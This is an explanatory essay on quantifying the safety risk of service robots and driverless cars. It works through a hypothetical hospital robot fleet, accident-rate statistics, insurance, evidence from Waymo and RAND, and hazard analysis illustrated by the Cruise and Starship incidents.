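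The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021; web page updated March 2026). For health regulation, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Coast Guard explains to its economists that such a figure does not mean a specific person's life is worth that much.

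Injuries are priced as fractions of a life in FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), which the American truck-safety agency uses to value crashes. The fraction is 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. With the transport department's figure, a serious injury comes to

0.105 × $14.2 million ≈ $1.49 million

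The hypothetical hospital rounds this figure to $1,500,000. FMCSA also adds medical bills, lost productivity and other economic costs, so the hospital's figure is, if anything, low.

Many people object morally to pricing injuries, and American agencies no longer agree on the practice. For decades, agencies under successive administrations broadly agreed on how to value reductions in the risk of death, according to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency has now stopped putting a money value on the benefits of its air pollution rules. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's arguments unsupported and contrary to its own guidelines. One can defend the method without treating its result as final. The Coast Guard reminds its economists that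 quantified costs and benefits should not be the only test of whether a regulation is justified.

### The invented hospital's calculation

Suppose each robot brings the hospital a benefit of $5 an hour after the hospital has paid for the lease, repairs and staff who rescue stuck robots. Kearsley's default method is to value an hour of paid work at twice the pre-tax wage. At the American median wage of $24.43, that is about $49 an hour, so $5 is worth about six minutes of paid work.

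Over the fleet's 200,000 robot-hours a year, the benefit is

200,000 × $5 = $1,000,000

The hospital must then subtract the expected cost of serious injuries, at $1,500,000 each.

| Accident rate | Expected injuries a year | Expected harm a year | Expected result a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 0.2 | $300,000 | +$700,000 |
| 1 per 300,000 hours | 0.67 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 2 | $3,000,000 | −$2,000,000 |

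The middle row is the break-even rate, at which expected harm exactly cancels the benefit. If *r* is the number of serious injuries per robot-hour, the hospital breaks even when

*r* × $1,500,000 = $5

*r* = 5 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 3.3 per million hours

The fleet's size does not appear in this equation because doubling the number of robots would double both the benefit and the expected harm. A larger fleet therefore cannot make up for a rate that is too high.

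Taking 0.105 of the lowest and highest values in Kearsley's range gives prices per injury of about $690,000 and $2.26 million, and break-even accident rates of about 7.2 and 2.2 per million hours. At either price, a rate of 1 per million hours is still low enough and a rate of 10 is too high. With these figures, the hospital can decide without resolving a threefold disagreement about the price, but it does need to resolve a tenfold disagreement about the accident rate.

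The $5 benefit is uncertain too. Decker, Fischer and Ott argue that comparing the costs and benefits of a robot and a human worker is speculative unless their work brings the same benefit. A human porter carrying blood samples may also give directions or notice a patient on the floor. If losing that help reduced the net benefit to $2 an hour, the break-even rate would fall to about 1.3 per million.

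In their simple model of a firm that can use either people or robots for each task, the cheapest arrangement is usually a mixture. The hospital could likewise use robots to move linen at night and keep porters for the crowded daytime corridors. This might increase the benefit and reduce the risk, because the robots would do the work they are best at and meet fewer people.

Even a positive result does not show who gains and who loses. In this calculation, the hospital receives the $1,000,000, while most of the $1,500,000 is harm to the injured person. If the hospital counted only the compensation it expected to pay as its loss, it could reach a different total.

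### What an insurer needs

The +$700,000 is an average that no single year would produce. If serious injuries occur independently at a rate of one per million hours, the hospital has about an 82% chance of a year without any, which would leave it $1,000,000 better off. In a year with one injury, it would lose $500,000. Insurance replaces this uneven cost with a regular premium.

If a claim cost the full $1,500,000, the insurer would need at least $1.50 per robot-hour to cover expected claims at the lower accident rate and $15 at the higher one, plus its expenses and profit. The hospital would not pay more than $5, since that is the whole benefit. The insurer therefore needs a reasonably good estimate of the accident rate to tell whether both sides would accept any premium.

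Insurance also needs suitable risks. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a risk is more insurable if there are many similar and independent exposures, losses are accidental, and it is clear when, where and why each loss occurred and how much it cost. The chance of loss should be calculable and the premium affordable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the classical criteria to Berliner (1982), who also considered the size of the largest possible loss, which should be limited, and the problem of one side knowing more than the other.

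The hospital fleet does well on some of these criteria. Collisions are accidental, and a robot's log can show when and where they happened. But fifty robots running the same software are not independent risks, because one faulty update could affect them all at once. The insurer Allianz expects autonomous machines to lead to fewer but more severe losses, which may accumulate in new ways. The maker also knows much more than the insurer about what the latest update changed.

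The rate would normally come from past claims, but PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* reports that insurers have little claims history for these machines. The same robot may be riskier in one warehouse than another because of the floor layout or how workers deal with it, and its software can change after the insurer writes the policy.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a way to price AI risks before good claims tables exist. The insurer would estimate expected losses from performance tests and usage data, adjust for the system's safeguards and the sector where it operates, and then add a charge for losses that might affect many customers at once. For the hospital fleet, the insurer would need test results and a count of robot-hours, which the maker and the hospital can supply.

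A high insurance quote would be a useful warning to the hospital about the accident rate, but a low quote is weaker evidence that the robots are safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that insurers competing to enter a new AI market would lower premiums to win customers and collect loss data, and would mostly wait to see what claims arrived. A premium of $2 an hour might therefore reflect the insurer's wish for market share more than a belief that accidents are rare.

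### A correct calculation with a guessed rate

This treatment suits the warehouse aisle best of the three settings, because closing the aisle keeps people away from the robot, much as the factory fence does. The firm still has to account for the worker who goes in to clear a jam, but it can train her and switch off the robot before she enters.

Based on this calculation, the hospital can ask the supplier for evidence that the rate of serious injuries is well below 3.3 per million hours. It does not need to know the exact rate.

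For a robot on the pavement, a fault tree can still help engineers find weak parts. But a break-even rate based only on listed collisions would be too high, because any harm missing from the list must also be subtracted from the benefit.

The injury rate for a new robot is often a guess, whatever the setting. Without using any records, the fault tree above assumed that the robot must stop for somebody once an hour and that one failure in ten causes a serious injury. If people instead step in front of the robot four times an hour, the injury rate rises from one to four per million hours, and the expected result falls from +$700,000 to −$200,000.

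Engineers have ways to work with such guesses. *Risk Structures* (2019) describes a method that turns experts' opinions about unknown failure rates into imprecise numbers for a reliability model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), on insurance for software agents, assumes loss sizes because systematic claims histories do not yet exist, and presents its results as tests of what those assumptions imply. This is a sound use of guessed figures as long as the assumptions are reported with the result. A hospital board that sees only "+$700,000" on a slide cannot tell whether the accident rate was measured over millions of hours of operation or guessed in a meeting.

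Refusing to calculate can also be dangerous. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more quantitative risk analysis. It relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. A robot supplier who knows that the hospital's limit is 3.3 injuries per million hours may instead be tempted to adjust the guess used in the calculation so that the result meets the limit.

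## How much operating experience supports an accident rate

The hospital can replace a guessed accident rate with a measured one by counting injuries over many hours of operation. But serious injuries are rare, so the count may stay at zero for the first few years. Zero injuries in 1,000 hours is much weaker evidence of a low accident rate than zero in a million hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose injuries happen independently and at a steady rate of *r* per robot-hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is

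P(no injuries) = e^(−*rn*)

where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the one for which

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/*n* per hour, which is known as the rule of three. A fleet with a rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of operating for *n* hours without an injury. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand.

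If the hospital tests one robot for a month, or about 333 hours, the bound is 9,000 injuries per million hours, which is 2,700 times the break-even rate of 3.3 per million. A clean year with the whole fleet lowers the bound to 15 per million, which is still too high. To get down to the break-even rate of one injury per 300,000 hours, the hospital needs

*n* = 3 × 300,000 = 900,000 hours

or 4.5 years of the whole fleet without a serious injury. If one injury occurs, the hospital must find the point at which a break-even fleet would have had only a 5% chance of one injury or none:

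e^(−*rn*) × (1 + *rn*) = 0.05

This gives *rn* ≈ 4.74, or about 1.4 million hours, which is just over seven years.

A good fleet can easily fail this test. With a true rate of 1 injury per million hours, it has only a 41% chance of completing 900,000 hours without an injury. If it fails, the hospital might continue to 1.4 million hours, but allowing this second attempt raises the chance of wrongly passing a break-even fleet from 5% to nearly 8%.

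It usually takes less operating experience to reveal that a robot is dangerous than to show that it is safe. A fleet with a rate of 10 per million would injure two people on average in its first year. Rates of common events are also much quicker to measure. The warehouse breaks even if the robot jams on one trip in 51, and it needs only about 150 trips without a jam to support a jam rate below that.

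### RAND's calculation for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

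Kalra and Paddock also considered two harder tests. One was to measure the cars' rate to within 20%. The other was to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are better than human drivers if their true rate is 20% lower.

| Test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
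| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Cars shown to be better, if 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Driving the 11 billion miles would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Their calculation assumes a constant failure rate and treats the human rate as exactly known. They considered the second assumption optimistic because the human rate is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

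Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticised RAND and others for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to estimate that billions of miles are needed. Young calculated that millions would usually be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. But RAND's tests in the billions involve roughly 100 deaths each, and a bell curve approximates counts of that size well. The two estimates probably differ mainly because they are for different goals. Distinguishing a fleet with almost no fatal crashes from human drivers takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20% improvement.

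RAND's assumption about fleet size is now out of date. It assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which would have driven about 22 million miles a year. Cars run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, now drive more than 4 million miles a week.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Researchers outside Waymo, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, have compared its cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The study leaves out motorways and counts only those Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

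| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist involved | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | Not given |

Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and the interval is narrow enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all include 1, which means equal rates, so there were too few of these crashes to show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous. Deaths are so rare that, at the human rate, only about 1.1 of Waymo's cars would have been in a fatal crash over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would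 therefore have had no fatal crash about a third of the time.

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. It counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. Both differences are statistically significant, so two questions that the IIHS data could not resolve are largely resolved with five times as much driving. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately.

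The same shortage of operating experience recurs in each new city. Over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo had none. A fleet only as safe as that driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

### What can distort the comparison

Under-reporting makes human drivers look safer than they are. People don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), whereas until 2025 American rules required driverless-car companies to report even trivial contact. To allow for this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged that people might have reported only 22% of them, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. Waymo instead raises the human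 injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in the injury rate would shrink to about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the result.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which Waymo vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. It also gives reductions of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars.

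Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that crashes involving driverless cars from several companies were less likely to injure someone than human drivers' crashes, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment are also 82% rarer. A city can reasonably count the injuries avoided because cars were empty as a benefit, but a passenger judging how well the car drives should discount them.

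The comparison also depends on the benchmark used for human drivers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better on either benchmark, but the size of their advantage is less certain than the confidence intervals indicate. Both benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, and as Teoh and colleagues point out, a fleet isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do.

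These results do not automatically apply to other companies. The rival company Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data but published no mileage, so outsiders could not calculate its crash rate. Companies with poor records have the least reason to publish their mileage.

A low accident rate in one place may not hold in another, or in the same place a year later. Hospital staff may keep clear of the robots when they are new, then start to cut in front of them after learning to trust them to stop. In the earlier fault-tree example, the injury rate rose from one to four per million hours when people stepped in front of the robot four times an hour instead of once. That increase would take the fleet past the break-even rate without any change to the robot, and nobody could foresee it from a first year without injuries.

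### Using what is known beforehand

The rule of three doesn't use what the hospital knew about the robot before it started counting. A Bayesian calculation can, but it normally needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and few assessors could justify so many numbers. When the data contain no accidents, the result may depend heavily on those probabilities.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a conservative version that needs much less. The assessor states how confident she is that the robot meets an engineering goal, which is an accident rate well below the limit she has to demonstrate. She then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement. If the robot has had no accidents, she assumes that its accident rate is either just low enough to meet the goal or just above the limit.

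Suppose the hospital is 90% confident that the injury rate is no more than a hundredth of the break-even rate. The odds that the robot is good are 9 to 1, and the hospital needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. It therefore needs a clean run that is 19/9 times as likely with a good robot as with a bad one. If *p* is the break-even rate and *g* is the goal,

e^((*p* − *g*)*n*) = 19/9

*n* = ln(19/9) ÷ (*p* − *g*) ≈ 226,000 hours

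| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Injury-free hours needed | Years of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 226,000 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 892,000 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 1,558,000 | 7.8 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. RAND's figure of 275 million miles falls to 69 million for an assessor with 90% confidence and rises to 476 million for one with 10% confidence.

The time saved depends on whether the 90% is justified. A supplier's assurance would not be enough to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, the record of similar systems, and a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the vehicle. Tests before deployment can also quickly undermine confidence. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source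 driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

The conservative method still assumes that the accident rate is constant and that miles are independent. Ten thousand trips along an empty corridor at night test a robot less thoroughly than the same number at varied hours. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method for assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent, and finds that failures in a row increase the testing required. The conservative method also requires many more miles than RAND's once accidents occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires about 79 billion miles to support a rate for which RAND's requires 5 billion.

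### Software updates

A software update can make a robot's earlier safety record much less useful. If the maker of the hospital robot releases new software every three months, the fleet logs only 50,000 hours on each version. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 60 injuries per million hours, 18 times the break-even rate, no matter how many years the fleet has run. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a commentary on testing self-driving cars, similarly argues that no fixed version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are enormous.

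Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles per release to detect differences. This is reasonable for measuring the company's effect on road safety so far, but a pooled average can hide a bad update. Suppose the hospital's robots run for 850,000 hours at 1 injury per million hours, and then for 50,000 hours at 20 per million after an update. The average is about 2 per million, which is below the break-even rate, but the current software's injury rate is six times the break-even rate.

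Zhao and colleagues calculate how much old experience an assessor can carry over. They suppose that a car's first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the assessor who began with 90% confidence. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no further miles from it. If she is 99% confident, she needs about 19 million more, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million. The same calculation applies if the software stays the same and the car moves to another city.

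Oddly, the 170 million is more than the 69 million that the first version needed. This is because she was 90% confident that the first version met a very demanding goal, but has only the weaker belief that the second is probably no worse than the first.

With the hospital's figures, if it were 99% confident in an update, it would need about four more months of injury-free operation by the whole fleet. If it were 80% confident, it would need nearly three years. If updates arrive every three months, the next one would arrive before even the four-month test finished. The hospital could ask for fewer updates, or for evidence that a particular update cannot affect how the robot moves and stops.

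### Deciding before the data suffice

An operator wants to know whether a robot is safe before deploying it, but only large-scale deployment can produce enough operating hours to show this. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose allowing deployment once the maker has enough evidence to expect acceptable safety, even if the margin of error still includes unacceptable accident rates, provided the maker commits to narrowing that margin after deployment.

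The evidence comes from rigorous engineering and as much testing and simulation as is practical. Rigorous engineering means, for example, that a developer should not train a learned system on the data reserved for its safety tests. After deployment, the company investigates near misses as well as accidents and corrects their causes without waiting for deaths. This depends on what Koopman and Wagner call a robust safety culture. They reject launching a poor product on the promise that later updates will fix it.

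Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Suppose the hospital robots have 100 near misses for every serious injury. At 1 injury per million hours, the fleet would average one injury every five years and 20 near misses a year. If the injury rate rose to 4 per million, there would be about 80 near misses a year, and the hospital would notice within months.

Near misses can be used to estimate the injury rate only if the ratio between the two stays roughly constant. An update might stop the robot from brushing past people, which causes most near misses, but not fix a rare brake failure that breaks bones. Near misses would then fall sharply while the injury rate hardly changed.

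Koopman and Wagner also set no figure for how strong the initial expectation of safety must be, so even a reckless maker could claim to have met it. A hospital or city council would find it hard to inspect a company's safety culture, and the company has a commercial interest in how it classifies near misses. Patients and passers-by bear the risk while the company learns. Koopman and Wagner write that the most important thing in the end will be whether people trust self-driving cars at least as much as human drivers, but people can trust a machine more or less than its safety justifies.

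The hospital can reduce some of this dependence on the maker through the contract. It could require access to the robots' logs, set its own definition of a near miss, and require the fleet to be paused after the first serious injury. Under this pause rule, a fleet that causes 1 serious injury per million hours would have about an 18% chance of being paused in its first year, and a fleet that causes 10 per million would have about an 86% chance. The hospital should agree on the rule with the supplier before the robots arrive, because after an injury the supplier will have a strong incentive to attribute it to chance.

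## Harms that the assessors have not listed

Counting robot-hours improves the estimates only for harms that assessors already track, so a harm nobody has thought of stays out of the calculation until it happens.

When the hospital doesn't know the probability of a collision, it can try high and low rates in the table's row for collisions. But if nobody has thought of a robot losing power in a fire doorway during an evacuation, the table has no row for that event, and nothing shows that one is missing. The total is then the same as if the hospital had listed the event with a probability of zero.

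An incomplete table of harms and benefits probably tends to make deployment look better than it is. A supplier has a strong incentive to list its robot's benefits, so the missing rows are more likely to be harms.

### What a guarantee for a learning robot covers

The hospital would not need to imagine everything that could go wrong if the maker could guarantee how the robot will behave. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) ask whether makers can give such a guarantee for robots that learn from examples. They start with the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which describes when a learner will probably find a nearly correct rule.

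In the simplest case, the learner has *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks one that fits all *n* randomly drawn examples. There is then at least a 95% chance that its rule is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln 20) ÷ ε

With a million candidate rules and a permitted error rate of 1 in 1,000, the learner needs about 16,800 examples. If there is only one candidate, ln *N* is zero and the formula becomes the rule of three.

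The result holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples, the labels are correct, and the candidates include a good one. Marino and Tamburrini point out that makers often cannot check the last two conditions. They add that some simple kinds of rule, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", are provably not PAC-learnable. That point is weaker than it sounds, because a learner can learn those rules if it may express its answer in a different form.

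Most makers test the robot on data kept back from training. But if the training and test data both came from the same tidy, well-lit corridor, the robot can do well on both and then do badly on the ward. The test supports a prediction about the ward only if the data represent the ward. Marino and Tamburrini argue that this assumption is as hard to justify as induction in general, which takes the past as a guide to the future. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) likewise call the assumptions behind robot learning conjectural.

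The problem of induction is not enough to rule out a learning robot, because hospitals also assume that the future will resemble the past when they use brakes, bridges and human porters. But it is harder to tell when that assumption will fail for a learned vision system. An engineer knows to distrust a brake's test record when heat, wear or water could stop it from working, but she often does not know which features of an image the vision system relies on. Induction becomes a practical concern once the hospital can identify a difference between the test data and its own building.

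Marino and Tamburrini's second argument, which does not depend on induction, is that even a valid guarantee that errors will be rare does not rule out disastrous errors. Suppose the maker of the hospital robot correctly guarantees that it will fail to recognise a person in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. Each robot meets somebody once an hour, so the fleet has 200,000 encounters a year. In 1 encounter in 100,000, the person is lying on the floor after a fall, and the robots never recognise people in that position. If they make no other mistakes, their error rate is a tenth of the guaranteed maximum, yet the fleet runs into two people lying on the floor every year. If both are seriously injured, that is 10 serious injuries per million hours, three times the break-even rate.

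Testing might easily miss the robot's failure to recognise a person on the floor. By the rule of three, 30,000 random encounters without an error are enough to support the guarantee, but there is a 74% chance that none of them involves a person on the floor. The hospital might have a row for "fails to recognise a person", but the problem would show up only if somebody thought of people on the floor and gave them a separate row.

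### Two rescue teams that nobody could rank

Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, traces severe uncertainty about robots to the complexity of the machine and to its interaction with surroundings that its designers do not know in advance. Machine learning adds to the complexity. Instead of writing the model herself, as in older methods, the designer chooses a family of models and a program builds the specific one from data, so she may not understand why it works or what will make it fail.

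Schiaffonati's main example is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak and sends rescuers a map. In one possible configuration, the robots have long-range sensors and can communicate over longer distances, but they are slow. In the other, they are faster but have short-range sensors and must stay closer together to communicate. According to her, nobody can work out in advance which configuration is better, because no method exists for predicting how each will perform in that building.

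The ranking could go either way, depending on the building's layout. A slow robot with a long range could survey a large open hall from the doorway, but in a building with many small rooms, walls would block its view and the faster robots would probably do better. After an explosion or a collapse, the old floor plan may not show which layout the building now has.

This example is better evidence of missing probabilities than of missing outcomes. The rescuers could list the outcomes they care about (how many victims the robots find, and how soon) before sending the robots in, but they have no well-founded way to say how likely each one is.

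Schiaffonati reports that even designers find it very hard to foresee how a robot will perform in places only slightly different from those where they tested it, so assessors may leave some harms off their list. Simulations help, but researchers often cannot tell why some simulated results carry over to the real world and others do not. In one case, researchers building a system to recognise places found that some networks trained to categorise scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects, which nobody could have predicted without running the experiment. That surprise was harmless and useful, but a robot that behaves unexpectedly in a corridor may hurt someone. She proposes learning through controlled experiments in the field.

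### What public spaces add

A pavement or station concourse has hazards that a home or office does not. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) found that EN ISO 13482:2014, the safety standard for personal care robots, lacked requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They attributed this to an implicit assumption that public spaces have the same hazards as private ones, and noted that the standard left out crowds, social norms and misbehaviour.

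Stopping is usually the safest thing for the hypothetical delivery robot to do in a quiet corridor, but it can be a hazard in a crowd. On a packed pavement, the person behind the robot may trip over it, and others may then fall over that person. If the robot waits for a clear path, it may never move again, and it will obstruct everyone else.

People follow social norms about how much room to leave each other and who should go first through a door. A robot that ignores these norms can, without touching an elderly pedestrian, frighten her into stepping off the kerb. An assessor who lists only collisions with the robot would miss any resulting injury.

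Misbehaviour includes teenagers sitting on the robot and people blocking it, kicking it or putting a traffic cone on its sensors. These acts are hard to list because people invent new ones, sometimes prompted by the robot's presence.

A later draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots in personal and commercial use but excludes industrial and medical applications. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards, cybersecurity and social effects. A standard's list of hazards is a good place for a city council to start, but the council should not assume that the list covers the hazards on its own streets.

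### Searching beyond the robot's task

Safety engineers look for hazards by going through a design step by step with prompts called guidewords, such as "omission", and asking what would happen if each step failed in that way. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014), Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues tried this on a design for a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in six sessions between April and June 2011.

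The guidewords worked well for faults inside the robot, helping the team see that the arm might hit the table or that a cup might slip from the gripper and spill. But the guidewords did not lead the team to consider things in the café that had nothing to do with serving drinks. The team worried that such a tidy method could mislead manufacturers into thinking their hazard assessment was complete.

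One line of their table gives the consequence of the arm failing to move at the bar as "Loss of service; no safety effect". The corresponding entry for a hospital robot would be that it fails to move and the delivery is late. That is correct almost everywhere in the building, but a robot that stops in a fire doorway during an evacuation could block people's escape. Engineers can miss this harm if they list the failure but not the places where it could happen.

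Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguish mission tasks, which are part of the robot's job, from non-mission tasks, which it must do to cope with everything else around it. For a robot waiter, fetching a drink is a mission task, while getting past a wet floor or a running child is a non-mission task. The researchers suggest that non-mission tasks may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

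Their alternative starts with the surroundings. Assessors first go through the background features of a place (its areas, surfaces, fixtures, and conditions such as light and temperature). They then go through its objects, sorted by shape and by whether they move, and finally its agents (people, animals and other machines). For each item they ask how the robot might interact with it, how that could go wrong and what would prevent harm.

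The team tried this method on three designs:

- **The robot waiter.** In under two hours, a group of four found that the robot could slip on spilt liquid or topple at a doorstep and hit somebody.
- **A search-and-rescue robot.** A group at the same workshop considered burning rooms and the danger of driving off an edge onto people below, but nobody involved had enough experience of rescue work to judge whether the list was good.
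- **A guide robot for a care home.** A master's student produced the longest list, which included full-height mirrors, spilt beads, fire sprinklers, people on stretchers and children playing with the robot. She also considered that the robot might mistake a staircase for a wall, or fall down it.

These trials show that the method can prompt assessors to think of more hazards, but we don't know what share of the hazards it finds, because nobody compared the lists with later accidents. The care-home list came from brainstorming rather than a visit to a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that it would not be complete enough for a commercial product.

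Categories based on shape cover every object, as their proponents argue, because every object has some shape. But assessors can correctly list a fire door under "surfaces" without asking what happens when a robot stops in the doorway. Hospital assessors would do better to walk the route with a porter, a nurse and the fire officer, because each knows about different things that go wrong there.

### Accidents checked against the list

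The reason assessors missed a harm matters for blame as well as for calculating risk. Under British safety law, as Dogramadzi and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a harm was not foreseeable. The harm's absence from the assessment is no defence if a reasonable search would have found it. Accidents also look more foreseeable after they happen, so judging whether one was foreseeable needs some caution.

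In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise must have listed hitting a pedestrian as a possible harm. Pulling over after a crash was a precaution, meant to get the car out of traffic. Probably nobody had listed the combination of the two, in which a car pulls over with a person beneath it. The public facts do not prove this, since engineers may have considered the combination and dismissed it as too rare. When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars the next month, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate,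 a test of a million miles would have had less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Once people knew what to look for, Cruise could estimate its frequency within weeks.

According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said that up to nine people were injured. Starship, which operates the robot, blamed the lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic signals, and rerouted its robots away from the junction. One of its managers said there were many lessons to learn but that exceptions happen, according to InternetUA's *Робот спричинив ДТП і втік* (2026).

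Misreading a traffic light is an obvious hazard for a robot that crosses roads, so the assessors very likely listed it but thought it rare. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) mentions a similar crash in April 2020, when a delivery robot ran into the wheel of a Tallinn bus without injuring anyone. An assessor who relied on that precedent would have put the cost of a collision with a bus at roughly the price of a robot. Using the transport department's value of a statistical life, nine injuries would come to about $380,000 even if all were minor. The assessors may not have listed harm to the passengers, because the robot never touched them.

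Accounts differ on what the robot did next. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that it left before the police arrived. Starship answered, citing its data, that the robot had been moved to a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. A lawsuit against Starship in Arizona also concerns a robot's behaviour after a collision. A parking attendant alleges that a delivery robot knocked her down in 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), and Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports her claim that it struck her repeatedly. These are allegations, but together with the Cruise crash they suggest an easy improvement. For every collision on its list, the hospital should also ask what the robot will do in the following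 minute.

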